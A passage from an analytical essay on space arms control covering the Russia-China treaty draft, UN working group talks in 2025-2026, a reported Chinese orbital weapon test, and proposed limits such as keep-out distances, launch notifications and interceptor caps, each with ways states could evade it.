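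Supporters of the draft reply that a state could own such a missile, but firing it at another country's satellite would break the promise not to use force. That promise does restrict states, but it would matter most in a war, when they are least likely to keep it. A state could not rely on it when deciding what to build in peacetime.

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, said at the UN on 21 October 2026 that China was willing to improve the draft on definition and verification, Xinhua reported. He described the draft as the only proposal for a legally binding agreement on weapons in space. It leaves verification to a possible later agreement. China could cite the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit as a precedent, since Washington accepted it without inspections, but neither side had much reason to cheat on that ban because orbital warheads had little military value then. Conventional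 weapons in orbit are useful enough that the United States has deployed some.

The events of 2026 strengthen the American objection about verification. Shiyan-33 was in orbit for seven months before it reportedly fired at a missile. If the draft had been in force, outsiders would have had no public evidence of a breach until then. They would have had the same problem with the American weapons. The reported test came within days of Li's speech, which makes China's support for the draft look less sincere but doesn't affect the draft's merits.

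### Rules on behaviour and the UN talks

For years the United States opposed the draft treaty without offering an alternative, and many developing countries sided with Russia and China. The Stimson Center describes how the United States and its allies later began arguing for rules about what states do in space instead of what they put there. The missile test pledge was the most successful result.

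Rules of behaviour suit orbit, where outsiders can see a satellite's movements but not its purpose. Two governments can agree that a satellite came within ten kilometres of another without agreeing on whether it is a weapon. But a state can keep any number of jammers waiting silently in orbit without breaking these rules. The rules can therefore prevent accidents and false alarms while states continue competing to deploy weapons. Li correctly told the UN that voluntary rules had failed to stop weapons from reaching orbit, but most of those rules were never meant to do that.

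A UN working group discussed rules of behaviour in space in 2022 and 2023. More than 70 countries took part, but they could not agree on a report, largely because of Russian opposition. A smaller group of government experts agreed on a report in 2024, which included a section on building confidence through openness, according to the Secure World Foundation.

In December 2023, the General Assembly approved two rival working groups, one on behaviour and the other on a binding treaty. Brazil and Egypt led an effort to merge them. The combined group is to meet for two five-day sessions a year until 2028 and recommend ways to prevent an arms race in space, according to nuclear-news' *United Nations Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2026).

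The group's first session, in April 2025, did not get beyond procedural matters. Raju reports that Russia kept raising objections and that states could not agree on an agenda or on admitting outside organisations. They agreed on both in July. West and a co-author called this cautious progress but criticised the group for not addressing key threats. That autumn, only the United States and Israel voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The United States (2025) urged the UN to move "beyond the narrow focus" on binding measures against placing weapons in space.

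The third session ran from 6 to 10 July 2026, according to the Philippine space agency, PhilSA (2026). States debated a ban on destructive tests more constructively than before, but still disagreed about which weapons to regulate, how to verify limits and where to start. The American delegate called the Outer Space Treaty "essential and sufficient" and said bans on technologies were unworkable. The European Union took a middle position in August, asking for rules of behaviour now and binding agreements later (The Brussels Times, *EU warns of rising threats in space*, 2026).

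The American announcement in September did not bring the two sides closer. Russia responded that a binding agreement could still prevent an arms race, according to Reuters' *Russia Says There is Still Time to Stop Arms Race in Space* (2026). In October Li said the United States had sent an extremely dangerous signal, and objected to "selective" arms control by countries that tolerate weapons in orbit. By early December the group had finished its second year with "arguably very little" to show for it, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense report. West told Breaking Defense that the opposing sides seemed to be living in two different worlds.

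The Lowy Institute suggests a simpler explanation for the stalemate, that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little. Russia and China want to ban weapons in orbit, which would stop Golden Dome. The United States prefers a pledge against the missile tests that Russia and China have carried out. But it has not made its own pledge binding, although it could do so on its own.

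### What new limits might change

In the repeated game, a limit can make restraint easier by reducing the gain from deploying, improving detection, increasing the penalty for being caught, or making false alarms less common.

| Proposal | What it would mainly change | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding ban on destructive missile tests | Cost of being caught | Aim to miss, test against missiles, or fire from orbit |
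| Draft treaty against weapons in orbit | Cost of being caught | Disguise a weapon as a servicing satellite |
| Ban on attacks at high altitude | Gain | Prepare an attack with an "inspection" satellite |
| Keep-out distances | False alarms; gain from weapons that work at close range | Jam or shoot from outside the zone |
| Notice of close approaches | False alarms | Announce a rehearsal for an attack as an inspection |
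| Reciprocal declarations | False alarms; cost of being caught | Declare some weapons and hide the rest |
| Limit on interceptor numbers | Gain | Put several interceptors on one satellite |

Carter proposed in 1985 to ban missile attacks on satellites above 3,000 kilometres and to keep lasers and similar weapons out of orbits above 1,000 kilometres. Satellites that warn of nuclear attack fly high, and blinding them could look like the start of a nuclear war. Carter thought an orbital weapon could reach them only by approaching slowly and conspicuously, giving their owner time to respond. That is less reassuring now that American and Chinese satellites routinely manoeuvre near others in geostationary orbit.

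A keep-out distance would give a satellite's owner time to react. Around geostationary orbit, a satellite closing at ten metres per second takes almost three hours to cover 100 kilometres. But in low orbit, two satellites on crossing paths can close that distance in about ten seconds, and satellites there pass near each other often. Suppose 10,000 satellites are spread evenly through a layer 250 kilometres deep, centred on an altitude of 550 kilometres, and typically pass at ten kilometres per second. Each would come within ten kilometres of another about 18 times a day. A workable rule would therefore have to apply only to slow approaches, in which one satellite nearly matches another's orbit.

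Keep-out distances could also make it harder to find weapons. Danagoulian's method for detecting a nuclear warhead requires an inspector to spend a week about four kilometres from the suspect satellite, and Huber's inspectors would have to come within three kilometres. A rule that kept satellites ten kilometres apart would reduce false alarms but also help hide a warhead, so it would need an exception for agreed inspections.

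Requiring advance notice of close approaches would still allow inspections. In the repeated game, a false-alarm rate of 5% per period raised the chance of detection needed for restraint to 0.21. If notice cut that rate to 1%, the required chance would fall to 0.13. If only one state were prone to error, the lower rate would also extend restraint from an average of 20 periods to 100. The benefit would be smaller if states did not believe the stated purpose of an approach, but an approach without notice would still be a clear breach.

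Allies already coordinate such approaches. An American satellite inspected a British one in September 2025, and France and the United States ran a similar exercise that December. Rivals would be harder to persuade, because notice gives the target time to hide what it is doing. Notice of launches is less sensitive. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other governments called for advance notice of long-range missile and space launches in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. China and Russia did not join. If China had given notice of a missile launch in October, other states would have known that a missile was coming but not that a satellite would fire at it.

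Reciprocal declarations would go further by having each state list its weapons in orbit. A false list would be risky, since anyone who later found an unlisted weapon could expose the lie. But a state could leave out a jammer that might never be found, and a rival with a complete list would know which satellites to attack first.

A simpler declaration is a promise not to be the first to put weapons in space, which Russia has made since 2004. Such a promise is hard to enforce when deployments are secret. The United States has acknowledged its weapons but has not said when it launched them, so Russia can now deploy its own and say it was not first.

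Limits on interceptor numbers would restrict the weapon that worries China and Russia most, and trackers could count the satellites fairly easily, but the right limit is hard to choose. In the Congressional Budget Office's design, only 20 of the 7,800 interceptors are within reach of a launch at any moment, or one in 390. A limit of 390 would therefore leave one within reach on average, and each missile needs two shots. Yet 390 interceptors could still threaten hundreds of satellites, because an attacker can wait until a satellite passes nearby.

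Even a small shield against North Korea would need so many interceptors that China and Russia would face thousands of potential anti-satellite weapons. A limit low enough to protect their satellites would therefore make the shield useless. A complete ban, like the one in the 1972 treaty, avoids this problem and is easier to check, because a single confirmed interceptor would be a breach.

Until recently the United States would have given up much more than anyone else under such a ban. China's reported test changes that a little, because the ban would also limit a Chinese weapon that could threaten American satellites and missiles. But to accept the ban, the United States would still have to want that limit more than a defence against North Korea.
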